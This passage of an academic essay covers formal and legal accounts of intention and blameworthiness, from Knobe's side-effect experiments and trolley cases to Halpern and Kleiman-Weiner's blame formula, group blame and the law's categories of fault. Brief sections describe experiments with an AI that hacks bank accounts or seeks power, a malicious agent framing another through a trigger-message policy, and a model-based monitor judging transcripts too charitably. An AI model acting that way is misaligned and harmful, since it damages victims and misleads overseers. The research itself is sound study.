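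The experiment is better evidence for the account of inference than for the removal test. All 11 arrangements used an ordinary side track, where killing the people on it does nothing to save the others, so whether Hank intended their deaths depends only on whether he wanted them dead. Testing whether people separate means from side effects as the definition does requires a harm that is useful to the agent. For this, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the looped track. In their model, the agent in the looped case intends to hit the man but not to kill him, so the model explains the harsher judgment only if being hit already counts as a harm.

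*Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Simon Fitzpatrick, 2014) raises the same difficulty about a better-known case. (He is not the Fitzpatrick who proposed treating some effects as constituting others.) Most people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, even to save five people. On a strict account, the person pushing intends the man to block the trolley but does not intend his injuries, because the injuries do not help to stop it. If people used the strict account and condemned only intended harm, they should find the push as acceptable as throwing a switch to divert the trolley. Fitzpatrick argues that Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency fits people's judgments better. If he is right, people's judgment that an action is impermissible is weak evidence that they think the agent intended the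 harm.

### "Intentionally" and "intended"

Another set of findings seems at first to contradict the counterfactual definitions. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In the first version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of its readers said that he helped the environment intentionally.

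Knobe found a similar gap with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said the lieutenant put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of it, 30% said he did so intentionally. This gap is called the *side-effect effect*. Participants in the two experiments also assigned much more blame for the harm (an average of 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) than praise for the help (1.4).

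The guarantee test implies that the chairman intended neither effect on the environment. He would have no reason to start the program if the profits were certain anyway, but he would still start it if only the environmental effect were certain. So most participants appear to disagree with the test about the harm.

They were answering a different question, though. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe asked some of 63 people whether the chairman harmed or helped the environment *intentionally*, and the rest whether it was his *intention* to do so. The table shows how many said yes.

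| Wording | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| "Intentionally" | 87% | 20% |
| "Intention" | 29% | 0% |

The second row is the relevant one because the formal definitions concern the intention with which an agent acts. Here 71% agreed with the guarantee test about the harm, and everyone agreed with it about the help. Each group had only about 16 people, and the 29% who did not agree about the harm are too many to ignore. Still, we would expect this result if ordinary speakers distinguish doing something intentionally from intending it, as Bratman does for the runner's sneakers.

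Two of Knobe's critics, Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, suggested that people call the harm intentional because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. In reply, Knobe avoided the word "intentional" and asked 77 people how natural it sounded to say that the chairman harmed the environment *in order to* increase profits. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average was 0.6, compared with −1 for the sentence about helping. Since we normally say "in order to" only of intentional actions, he concluded that the asymmetry doesn't arise only because people avoid a misleading denial. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, object that his original interpretation rests on an abstract summary of the case that differs from the story people read. In the summary, the chairman simply doesn't care about a side effect, whereas in the story someone warns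 him about it and he dismisses the warning out loud.

### Changing the attitude instead of the outcome

To explain the side-effect effect, Quillien and German propose that people consider an outcome intentional to the extent that the agent's attitude towards it caused it. The attitude can be neutral or even negative, as long as a different attitude would have prevented the outcome.

Suppose the chairman values the program's profits at 10 and doesn't care about the environment. We expect a decent person to care about it, so suppose such a person would value harm to the environment at −20 and help at 20. If the chairman had these values, the harmful program would be worth 10 − 20 = −10 to him and he would cancel it, so his indifference affected whether the environment was harmed. It didn't affect whether the environment was helped, because the helpful program would be worth 10 + 20 = 30 and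 he would still start it.

The guarantee test keeps the agent's attitudes as they are and fixes the outcome, whereas this proposal changes the attitude and lets the outcome follow. The two can therefore give different results for the chairman without either being wrong, because they test different things.

Quillien and German gave the chairman's story to 198 people and found the asymmetry in judgments of causation too. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the claim that his not caring caused the harm at 7.2 on average, but the claim that it caused the help at only 4.4. Their ratings of whether he acted intentionally averaged 7.3 for the harm and 3.1 for the help.

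They concede that a critic could have predicted this result without their theory, since other researchers had already found similar asymmetries in many kinds of judgment. In their stronger test, two members of a university committee both vote to buy a professor new computers. Mr A almost always votes yes, and Mr B almost always votes no. Theories of causal judgment predict that an unusual event will seem more of a cause when several events were needed together, but less of one when any one of them would have been enough. Judgments of intentionality followed this pattern. When both votes were needed, participants thought Mr B gave the professor the computers more intentionally than Mr A did (5.7 against 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7). When one vote was enough, the ratings reversed (4.8 against 5.4). These differences are small, but a general tendency to see more intention in unusual behaviour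 could not explain the reversal.

Other tests covered luck and deviant causal chains. In one, Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when she runs him over and kills him. Participants rated the killing 6.8 out of 7 for intentionality if she recognised him and sped up, but 2.8 if she didn't know who he was and braked too late. They rated whether her desire to kill Bob caused his death at 6.2 in the first version and 3.5 in the second.

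In another case, a chip in an employee's brain detects that the employee would like the room cooler, and the building turns on the air conditioning without waiting for a request. People agreed more that the employee's wish cooled the room (4.6) than that the employee cooled it intentionally (3.2). When employees had to make the request in their heads, the two ratings were almost equal. So people seem to consider an outcome intentional only if the person's attitude caused it through a decision.

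The proposal has trouble with an unskilled marksman who shoots at his aunt and kills her by luck. Most people say he killed her intentionally, though they usually deny that a lucky shot at a target was intentional. Quillien and German admit that current theories of causation don't settle whether his wickedness should count for more than his luck. In a later experiment with 198 people, Quillien found that judgments of causation followed the same pattern. These judgments also predicted judgments of intentionality better than did judgments of whether the marksman knew how to hit the target or had raised his chance of hitting it.

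Quillien also discusses a puzzle about means in which Joan, who wants to kill Bill, pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison, and it happens to open. People tend to say that she killed Bill intentionally but didn't open box eight intentionally. The guarantee test would count both as intended, since she would have no need to pull the lever if box eight were going to open anyway. Quillien's explanation is that Joan would have left the lever alone if she hadn't wanted Bill dead, but might still have pulled it, and opened box eight, if she had wanted to open a different box.

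In all these experiments, people judged whether an agent did something "intentionally". The results show that an assessor can't use this question to check a definition of the purpose for which someone acted, but they don't refute such a definition. The question in the trolley experiment, whether Hank acted *in order to* kill, was much closer to what the definition is about.

### The presumption of good intentions

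The prior in the trolley model assumed that few people want anyone dead. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie argue in *Presumed Innocent?* that observers need some such assumption because what they see is often compatible with several goals. For example, if you raise your hand in class, you may signal that you have an answer and also hit someone who has just stood up. The movement is an equally efficient way to do either, so its efficiency doesn't show observers which one you intended.

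Levine and colleagues propose a *good intention prior*. When an action has a good effect and a bad one, people presume that the agent intended only the good effect, unless evidence rebuts this. Experiments with adults and preschool children support the presumption. It also fits the trolley results, where participants always judged an intention to save more likely than an intention to kill. Levine and colleagues leave open whether the presumption is learned or innate. If people learn it, its accuracy depends on how closely the agents they learned from resemble the one they are judging.

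How much trouble someone takes is one kind of evidence that can overcome the presumption. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) studies this with short animations instead of written stories. In an early draft, a blue figure can see a fireball and isn't hurt by it, while a green figure can't see it and gets burned on contact. Viewers might watch the blue figure push the green one into the fireball, then judge how badly the blue figure behaved.

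Sosa and colleagues argue that viewers make such judgments by first inferring what the attacker wants. Earlier researchers had linked the judgments directly to visible features, such as how far the attacker travels. In the Sosa model, an agent's utility is the reward from an outcome minus the effort of the action, measured as the physical force the agent exerts over time. If the blue figure uses 8 units of effort to burn the green one, the result must be worth at least 8 to it, whereas a light push that takes 1 unit shows only that the result is worth at least 1. The model therefore predicts harsher judgments when the attacker puts more effort into the harm itself. Other effort, such as running in circles beforehand, makes no difference. The draft reports that the model captured people's judgments in two experiments. The published version reports three and adds the causal role of the agent's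 action.

Effort shows how much an agent valued a result, but not why. A figure that struggles to push someone into a fireball might enjoy the harm or need it to achieve another goal, and a viewer would have to see more of the scene to tell which.

### AI systems as judges

Language models can also make these judgments, and developers increasingly use them to read other systems' transcripts. In 2024, Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues used causal graphs to generate moral dilemmas and presented them to people and to two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both the people and the models gave higher ratings of intention and lower ratings of permissibility when a harm was a necessary means than when it was a side effect. The 2015 trolley experiment lacked this contrast. Both models are now long out of date, and similar average ratings don't show that a model reaches its judgments the way people do.

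More recently, the Hugging Face investigators worried that GPT-5.6 Sol had summarised the agents' transcripts too charitably, which is also a reason for caution. A strong presumption of good intentions would make summaries too charitable, although nobody has shown that it was the cause here.

### AI systems as the judged

Research on how people judge AI systems has mostly measured causation and blame, and results vary with the setting. In 2025, Brailsford and colleagues found that people assigned more responsibility to AI systems than to humans in everyday collaboration, while Qiao and colleagues found that people judged the two similarly in healthcare.

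Carro and Lagnado (2026) review these studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* and report five experiments of their own, all based on a single story. A user gives an AI system an instruction, the system hacks bank accounts, and the account holders lose money. They varied whether the user asked for hacking or only for money. They also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table shows average ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much each party caused the losses.

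| Instruction | Gives the instruction | Does the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| "Make money by hacking" | Human: 82 | AI: 62 |
| "Make money" | Human: 51 | AI: 80 |
| "Make money by hacking" | AI: 56 | Human: 84 |
| "Make money" | AI: 27 | Human: 93 |

When the instruction mentioned only money, participants saw whoever chose to hack as the main cause. When it specified hacking, they saw the human as the main cause, whether the human gave the instruction or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has little freedom to refuse an instruction, whereas a human given the same instruction could have said no. Participants rated the AI 78 when it had still more independence, deciding for itself to seek power and then choosing hacking as a way to get money. This was about the same as when it chose only the means.

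None of the rating questions asked what the AI or the human *intended*, so these results are only indirect evidence about intention. In the first experiment, 26% of participants' written explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20% mentioned autonomy. Participants also rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses when it had chosen to hack (69) than when the user had told it to (52), although the hack was the same in both cases.

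Participants' causal ratings also depended on how the system was described. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants gave the developer a high causal rating and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. In the last experiment, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool (78) as more of a cause than the language model (69). The user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had given the same instruction.

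## From intention to degrees of blame

Bob did not light the fire to destroy Alice's car, but Alice can reasonably blame him for destroying it. Intention alone therefore does not determine how responsible someone is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner divide moral responsibility into three components: whether the action caused the outcome, whether the agent intended it, and how blameworthy the agent was for it. They do not merge these into a single score because they think it is unclear how to combine intention and blame.

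### How the formula works

The *degree of blameworthiness* is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent did *a* and could have done *a′* instead. For a bad outcome, let δ be the amount by which *a* made it more likely than *a′* would have, or 0 if *a* made it no more likely. Let *c* be the cost of an action, and let *N* be a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's blameworthiness relative to *a′* is

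δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*,

and the overall degree is the highest value that any alternative gives.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if an agent leaves a lever alone. Pulling it would not help five of them, but it would cut the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If the agent leaves the lever alone, δ for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If pulling costs 4 more than not pulling and *N* is 10, the agent's blameworthiness for that death is 0.8 × (10 − 4)/10 = 0.48. Its blameworthiness for the other five deaths is 0, because it could not have prevented them.

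*N* controls how far cost excuses the agent. With *N* = 5 the result would be 0.16, and with *N* = 100 it would be 0.77. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect *N* to vary with the situation and call the choice somewhat subjective. The modeller also has to decide which losses count as costs, and they have in mind things like effort, danger and emotional strain. On that reading, leaving the garage alone would have cost Bob nothing, so his blameworthiness for the car is 1. Also counting the expected gain of 30 that Bob would have given up would make greed an excuse and, with *N* = 40, lower his blameworthiness to 0.25.

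The formula for blameworthiness does not include intention. An agent who diverts the ordinary trolley has a blameworthiness of 1 for the death of the man on the side track, even though the agent intended only to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that some people would call this agent responsible for the death but not to blame for it.

The formula also doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. A gunman with a 30% chance of killing his victim gets 0.3 whether he hits or misses. A distant assassin with a 1% chance gets 0.01, even if the bullet hits. A drunk driver with a 5% chance of killing someone gets a higher number than the assassin. So the number cannot rank wrongs by itself, and an assessor still needs to know what each agent intended and caused.

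### Whose probabilities to use

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not always use the agent's own probabilities in the formula. Using the drunk driver's own probabilities would make his blameworthiness for running over a pedestrian close to 0, so being drunk would excuse him. An assessor might use a sober person's probabilities instead.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss a doctor whose patient has high blood pressure and dies from a drug that is dangerous for such people. Suppose that the drug kills half of patients with high blood pressure and nobody else, that one patient in five has high blood pressure, and that this patient would have survived without treatment. If we ignore costs, the doctor's blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula depends on what we take the doctor to know:

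| Knowledge assumed | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|
| The doctor's own, without having read the warning | 0 |
| The warning | 0.1 |
| The warning and the patient's blood pressure | 0.5 |

A lawyer could argue for the last row, on the grounds that a doctor who knew of the danger would have checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula does not determine which state of knowledge to use, and Chockler and Halpern say it is the lawyer's job to convince the court that this is the right one.

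### Why praise requires intention

If we applied the same formula to good outcomes, almost everyone would deserve praise. Anyone who does nothing to Tom could have shot him instead, so they would score 1 for his survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure praise by comparing an action only with a default, usually doing nothing. They also increase the praise if the good deed required a sacrifice, and set it to 0 if the agent did not intend the good outcome.

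Suppose a swimmer will drown if a bystander does nothing. Swimming out has a 0.8 chance of saving him and a cost of 4, on a scale where the maximum is 10. The bystander's praise is 0.8 for the improved chance, plus four-tenths of the remaining 0.2 for the cost, which makes 0.88. (The published formula adds the scale's maximum to the cost, which would give 1.08, although praise is meant to be at most 1.) If throwing a rope would have worked just as well at a cost of 1, only that cost counts, and the praise is 0.82. If the bystander swam out to fetch his hat and the swimmer happened to grab hold of him, the praise is 0.

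Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner justify the requirement by noting that we don't usually praise people for results they didn't intend, though we may well blame them. A possible explanation is that it is a fault to ignore a harm you foresee but no merit to bring about a benefit you don't care about. Knobe's participants judged the company chairman roughly this way, giving him much more blame for the harm than praise for the help.

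### Jones and the backup plan

Harry Frankfurt devised a well-known case to test whether people can be responsible for something they could not have avoided. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. If Jones does not poison Smith's drink, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink without help from Black, and Smith dies.

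The poisoning is an actual cause of the death, because Smith would have lived without it if we hold fixed that Black did not step in. To check what Jones intended, suppose that Smith's death adds 10 to Jones's utility, poisoning subtracts 1 and shooting subtracts 3. If Jones is certain that Black would succeed, poisoning has a utility of 9 and holding back has a utility of 7. Guaranteeing only the death leaves holding back at 7, because Jones would still end up shooting. Guaranteeing both that Smith dies and that Jones does not shoot raises it to 10. Neither guarantee alone makes holding back as good as poisoning, so Jones intended the death and also intended to avoid shooting.

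Let *q* be the probability that Black would succeed. Smith certainly dies if Jones poisons him, and dies with probability *q* if Jones does not, so Jones's blameworthiness is 1 − *q*, ignoring costs. His blameworthiness is 0.1 if *q* is 0.9, and 0 if *q* is 1, even though he intended and caused the death. In many versions of the story, Jones has never heard of Black. *q* is then 0 by Jones's own probabilities, so he is fully blameworthy.

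Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend the result with a more realistic case. Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will declare Smith the winner if he loses. If the army were certain to succeed, it would seem reasonable not to blame Jones at all for Smith's victory. They add that in practice nobody could be certain of this, so some blame would remain.

But casting a vote isn't wrong, whereas poisoning someone is wrong even if there is a backup. The point about certainty doesn't help much either, since a backup that is 99% reliable still reduces the poisoner's blameworthiness to 0.01. Jones could even hire Black and then cite him as a mitigating factor. We could block this by treating the hiring and the poisoning as one action and comparing it with doing neither, but that wouldn't work if Black volunteered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can reply that intention and causation still count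 against Jones. However, they also say that his moral responsibility falls as Black becomes more reliable, and a critic who thinks that intending murder should count in full will reject that.

### Beckers's alternative

Beckers keeps Jones responsible by giving more weight to causation. On this account, an agent who causes an outcome is responsible for it if the agent believed that some alternative either

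1. would have made the outcome less likely, or
2. would have left it equally likely, but made the agent less likely to cause it.

Jones meets the second condition even if he is certain that Black would succeed. Smith would die either way, but under Beckers's definition of causation, poisoning Smith would cause his death and refraining would not.

The order of the conditions matters. In an earlier account by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, the condition is only that the agent failed to minimise the chance of *causing* the outcome. Beckers objects with an example in which a bomb is wired to two switches. An assassin controls one of them and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will turn on the other. The bomb will certainly explode if he turns on his own switch, and otherwise will explode only if his colleague acts. But because of the wiring, turning the switch on has a 0.4 chance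 of being a cause of the explosion, while leaving it off has a 0.6 chance. Turning it on therefore minimises his chance of causing the explosion, which would excuse him under Braham and van Hees's condition, but not under Beckers's, because it also raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It adds the increase in the chance of the outcome to α times the increase in the chance of causing it, where α is a weight that the assessor chooses. With α = 0.5, the results for Jones are as follows:

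| Chance that Black would succeed | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Black's reliability still affects the result but can no longer reduce it to 0. This only partly answers the critic, because Beckers's definition does not mention intention. Jones would get the same score if Smith's death were an unwelcome side effect of something else Jones wanted. Beckers treats responsibility as a precondition for blame and suggests that a definition of blame may have to reintroduce intention.

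### Blame for what a group does

Backups are common in groups, where each member can say that the others would have caused the harm anyway. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen who share a lake. The fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish, and all 100 do. Suppose each was 99.9% sure that at least 10 others would overfish. Holding back would have had at most a 0.001 chance of making a difference, so each fisherman's blameworthiness is at most 0.001. The 100 scores add up to at most 0.1, although together the fishermen wiped out the fish.

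Chockler and Halpern's earlier measure handles this better. An agent who is a cause of an outcome has a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the 6 supporters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, 5 others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. At the lake, 90 others would have to stop overfishing, so each fisherman has a degree of 1/91.

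In the 11–0 vote, the degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6, so they are not shares of a total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they do not behave like probabilities. They also ignore what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is an agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what it knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that one rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. By design, neither measure considers intention or what an agent would have had to give up to act differently.

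Friedenberg and Halpern include costs by first assessing the group as a whole. They calculate how much its members could have reduced the chance of the outcome by coordinating, then apply the usual discount for the cost of coordinating. Suppose a system of fines would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 1 to 0.1, at a cost of 20 on a scale of 100. The group's blameworthiness is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the fishermen had no common language, coordination would have cost far more and the group would be much less to blame.

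To divide the group's blame, they use the *Shapley value*, a standard method from game theory. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's blameworthiness when they join it, averaged over every possible order of joining. If the fishermen are all alike, each gets 0.0072. In another example, a committee of seven fails to pass a good bill because five members vote no. A member who voted no gets about 0.07 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000, and 0.12 if it would have cost 500. Even a member who voted yes gets 0.02, because she could have put pressure on the others.

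Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject this step. Cooper argued that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members, just as a stew's taste cannot be divided among its ingredients. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mentions a more practical objection, that the Shapley value can assign the most blame to whoever contributed most to a shared task.

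*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to an example in which two driverless cars approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. The first car would fail to stop with probability 0.2 if it braked, and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash would have been 0.12 if both had braked, 0.2 if only the first had, and 0.6 if only the second had.

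- The first car gets ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64.
- The second car gets ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The first car is more responsible because it had the better chance of stopping. The two scores add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk neither car could have removed.

### Computing blame in practice

All these calculations take the probabilities and costs as given. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, wrote a program that learns them from records of people's decisions and applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. One set of records came from a small survey about trolley dilemmas. In one test, the agent diverts a trolley away from a crowd of 100 without knowing whether the people on the side track are strangers or the agent's family. When the chance that they were family rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the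 agent's blameworthiness for the family's deaths rose from 0.264 to 0.554. For an agent who did nothing, blameworthiness for the 100 deaths fell from 0.153 to 0.110, because intervening had become more costly.

These results are in the expected direction, but Hammond and Belle did not compare them with people's judgments of blame. The program learns utilities by assuming that people choose an option more often when they expect more utility from it. Hammond and Belle found no clear sign of this pattern in a second dataset, from more than 1,000 players of a management game. The program also measures an action's cost by its overall expected utility, so Bob's lost profit would count in his favour.

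Computing blameworthiness is otherwise easier than testing for intention, because it doesn't require searching through sets of outcomes. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible situations, most of which a program can rule out in advance. In the trolley survey, simple logical constraints reduced more than 8 million combinations of values to 180.

For teams of AI agents, the records may be unreliable. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose that agents sign every message they send each other, so that an auditor can calculate Chockler and Halpern's degrees from records that nobody can secretly alter. They also show how a malicious agent could frame an innocent one by adopting a policy of issuing a harmful command if and only if it receives a certain harmless message. If the innocent agent sends that message, it becomes a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility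 of 1. Du and Chen therefore find an agent culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it.

Other researchers want agents to use these measures when deciding what to do. Mu and Najib show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their rewards against their share of responsibility, and *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) builds a definition of blame into the reward that a system learns from. The choice of definition strongly affects how such agents behave. An agent trying to minimise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure would have almost no reason to avoid contributing to a harm it expected others to cause anyway, so a hundred such agents could empty the lake as the fishermen did.

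## Matching formal intention to the law's categories of fault

Criminal courts sort a defendant's state of mind into one of a few categories rather than scoring it from 0 to 1, and the category can decide whether a killing is murder or manslaughter. We can express each category as a condition on a causal model, but the guarantee test covers only the most serious one.

### American and English categories

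The *Model Penal Code*, which many US states have adopted at least in part, has four levels of fault. Suppose Bob's fire destroys Alice's car.

- Bob acted *purposely* if destroying the car was his "conscious object".
- He acted *knowingly* if he was aware that the fire was practically certain to destroy it.
- He acted *recklessly* if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk to it, in a way that departed grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
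- He acted *negligently* if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't, perhaps because he never checked what was parked beside the garage.

Each crime requires a particular level, and proof of a higher level always satisfies a lower one.

English law instead divides intention into direct and oblique. A person directly intends a result if their purpose was to cause it, and obliquely intends a side effect they knew was virtually certain. American statutes often use "intentionally" for purpose alone, as the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* does, which can cause confusion. Under Pennsylvania law, the owner who bombs a plane for the insurance money kills the passengers knowingly, but English law may count the killing as intentional.

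The leading English case is *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find this intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. To find intention in such cases, a jury must be sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, and that the defendant appreciated this.

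Lawyers disagree about whether this kind of foresight is intention or only evidence of it. In Woollin's case, Lord Steyn said that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended one. But *Woollin*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that an earlier decision had seemed to treat foresight as only evidence, except perhaps where the result was inevitable. If foresight were only evidence of a purpose, the plane's owner could rebut it by showing that the deaths were of no use to him. A court can therefore convict him of murder only if it treats foresight as a form of intention.

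The table expresses each category as a condition on a causal model. *C* is a threshold close to 1.

| Category | Condition | Needs the agent's utilities? | Needs the agent's beliefs? | Needs an outside standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, or direct intent | The result passes the guarantee test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oblique intent | The result is a side effect with a probability above *C* | Only to identify the aim | Yes | Only to set *C* |
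| Knowledge | The result has a probability above *C* | No | Yes | Only to set *C* |
| Recklessness | The agent sees a lower but substantial probability, and the risk is unjustified | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence | A reasonable person would see such a probability, and the risk is unjustified | No | No | Yes |

No single probability threshold works for every harm in the lower two rows. As Ashton points out, a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Under the Code, courts must also consider the purpose of the conduct, so the agent's aims can affect whether a risk was justified. For software, it is an open question whether the standard should be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm.

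### Why the tests find only direct intent

Direct intent covers means as well as ends. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The guarantee test gives the same result, because he would not have needed to offer a bribe if the mayor had been certain to take one anyway.

But when utilities are additive, the test excludes any side effect that the agent dislikes or doesn't care about, however certain it is, because guaranteeing that effect would not make the alternative better. The plane's owner therefore does not directly intend the deaths. Ward and colleagues state that their definition captures only direct intent.

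The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed a simpler test with the same result. As Ashton and Franklin (2025) report in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Duff held that people intend the effects whose absence would make them consider their action a failure. If every passenger survived the explosion, the owner would still collect the money and not think the plan had failed.

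A definition written for courts can easily lose this distinction. In a draft of *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton allows an "implicit aim", by which an agent can directly intend a foreseeable result if some other available action was less likely to cause it. Ashton's example is a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head and denies wanting to harm him. But the rule also implies that the owner directly intended the passengers' deaths, because going shopping was less likely to kill them than planting a bomb. It likewise implies that Bob directly intended to destroy Alice's car. Nearly every foreseen side effect would count as an aim, so almost no cases would be left for oblique intent to cover.

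### A threshold for side effects

Ashton's other proposal keeps the counterfactual definitions of direct intent and adds a separate rule for side effects. Suppose an agent does *a* in order to bring about *o*. The agent obliquely intends a side effect *s* if either of these conditions holds:

- (a) P(*s* | *a*) > *C*
- (b) P(*s* and *o* | *a*) / P(*o* | *a*) > *C*

The probabilities are the agent's own, and P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* if the agent does *a*. Clause (a) covers side effects that are nearly certain to follow from the action, and clause (b) covers those nearly certain to occur if the agent's aim succeeds. Neither clause contains utilities, so an assessor doesn't have to know how much the agent valued anything. Under clause (a), the assessor only needs to know that the agent had some other aim.

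Clause (b) is needed for cases like the bomb that has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. If *C* is 0.95, clause (a) fails because the probability that the passengers die is 0.015. But the owner gets paid only if the plane explodes, and everyone dies if it does. Clause (b) therefore gives 0.015 / 0.015 = 1, and the owner obliquely intended the deaths. If the passengers had parachutes that would save all of them in half of all explosions, clause (b) would give 0.5, and the owner would at most have been reckless about their deaths.

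The wording of the law does not always lead to this result. The direction in Woollin's case covers only what was virtually certain to result from the defendant's *actions*, and the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge has the same limit. Read literally, neither covers the unreliable bomb. Clause (b) instead follows a Law Commission draft, in which the test is what the person knew would happen "if he were to succeed in his purpose". This treats side effects consistently with aims, since a person can also directly intend an outcome that is unlikely.

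The formula requires that the side effect be probable, but not that the agent cause it. If the owner is sure that it will rain tomorrow, then rain has a high probability given the bombing, and the formula counts it as obliquely intended. To avoid this, the formula needs the causal condition in Ashton's verbal definition, which requires that the action, or the intended result together with the action, cause the side effect.

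### The father in the burning house

The legal scholar J. C. Smith thought a rule for side effects also needed an exception. A father is trapped with his child in a burning house. The child will die if they stay, so he throws the child from a window, knowing the fall will seriously injure the child. Smith argued that people should not count as obliquely intending a result it was their purpose to avoid.

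Ashton's formula includes a version of this exception, because a variable that the agent directly intends to affect cannot also be a side effect. Suppose the father thinks the fall has a 96% chance of killing the child, and throws the child because staying would certainly be fatal. The probability of death exceeds 0.95, but he was trying to affect whether the child lived, so under the formula he did not obliquely intend the death.

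How the injury is classified depends on how the model's variables are chosen, and that choice should not affect the father's guilt. If the model has one variable for whether the child survives and another for whether the child breaks a leg, the broken leg is a nearly certain side effect and the father obliquely intended it. If a single variable records whether the child is dead, injured or unharmed, he was trying to affect that variable, so the exception covers the injury as well.

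A better approach is to accept that he knowingly injured the child and excuse him on other grounds. Ashton notes that the defence of necessity is separate from any theory of intent. He is also blameless under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness if we count both death and injury as serious harm. Throwing the child did not make serious harm more likely, because the fire was certain to cause it anyway.

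### Scoring the definitions

Ashton proposed a list of requirements for any definition of intent that courts could apply to algorithms. Ward and colleagues set out seven of them and say that their definition meets several that the 2018 definition does not. When we check each requirement, the difference between the two definitions looks smaller than they claim.

| Requirement | 2018 definition | 2024 definition |
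|---|---|---|
| The agent foresees the result as an effect of its action | Partly | Yes |
| The result need not be likely | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseeability and causation depend on the agent's beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes | Yes, if we check every setting |
| Necessary means to an intended end are also intended | In the standard cases | In the standard cases |
| Side effects can be obliquely intended | No | No |
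| Intending the results of later actions requires commitment to them | Not covered | Assumed |

The 2018 definition only partly meets the first requirement because it can count the videos that play to sleeping viewers as intended. The 2024 definition needs careful reading when a plan fails. If the bomb turns out to be a dud, for example, we have to check the setting in which it would have worked to find that the owner intended to be paid.

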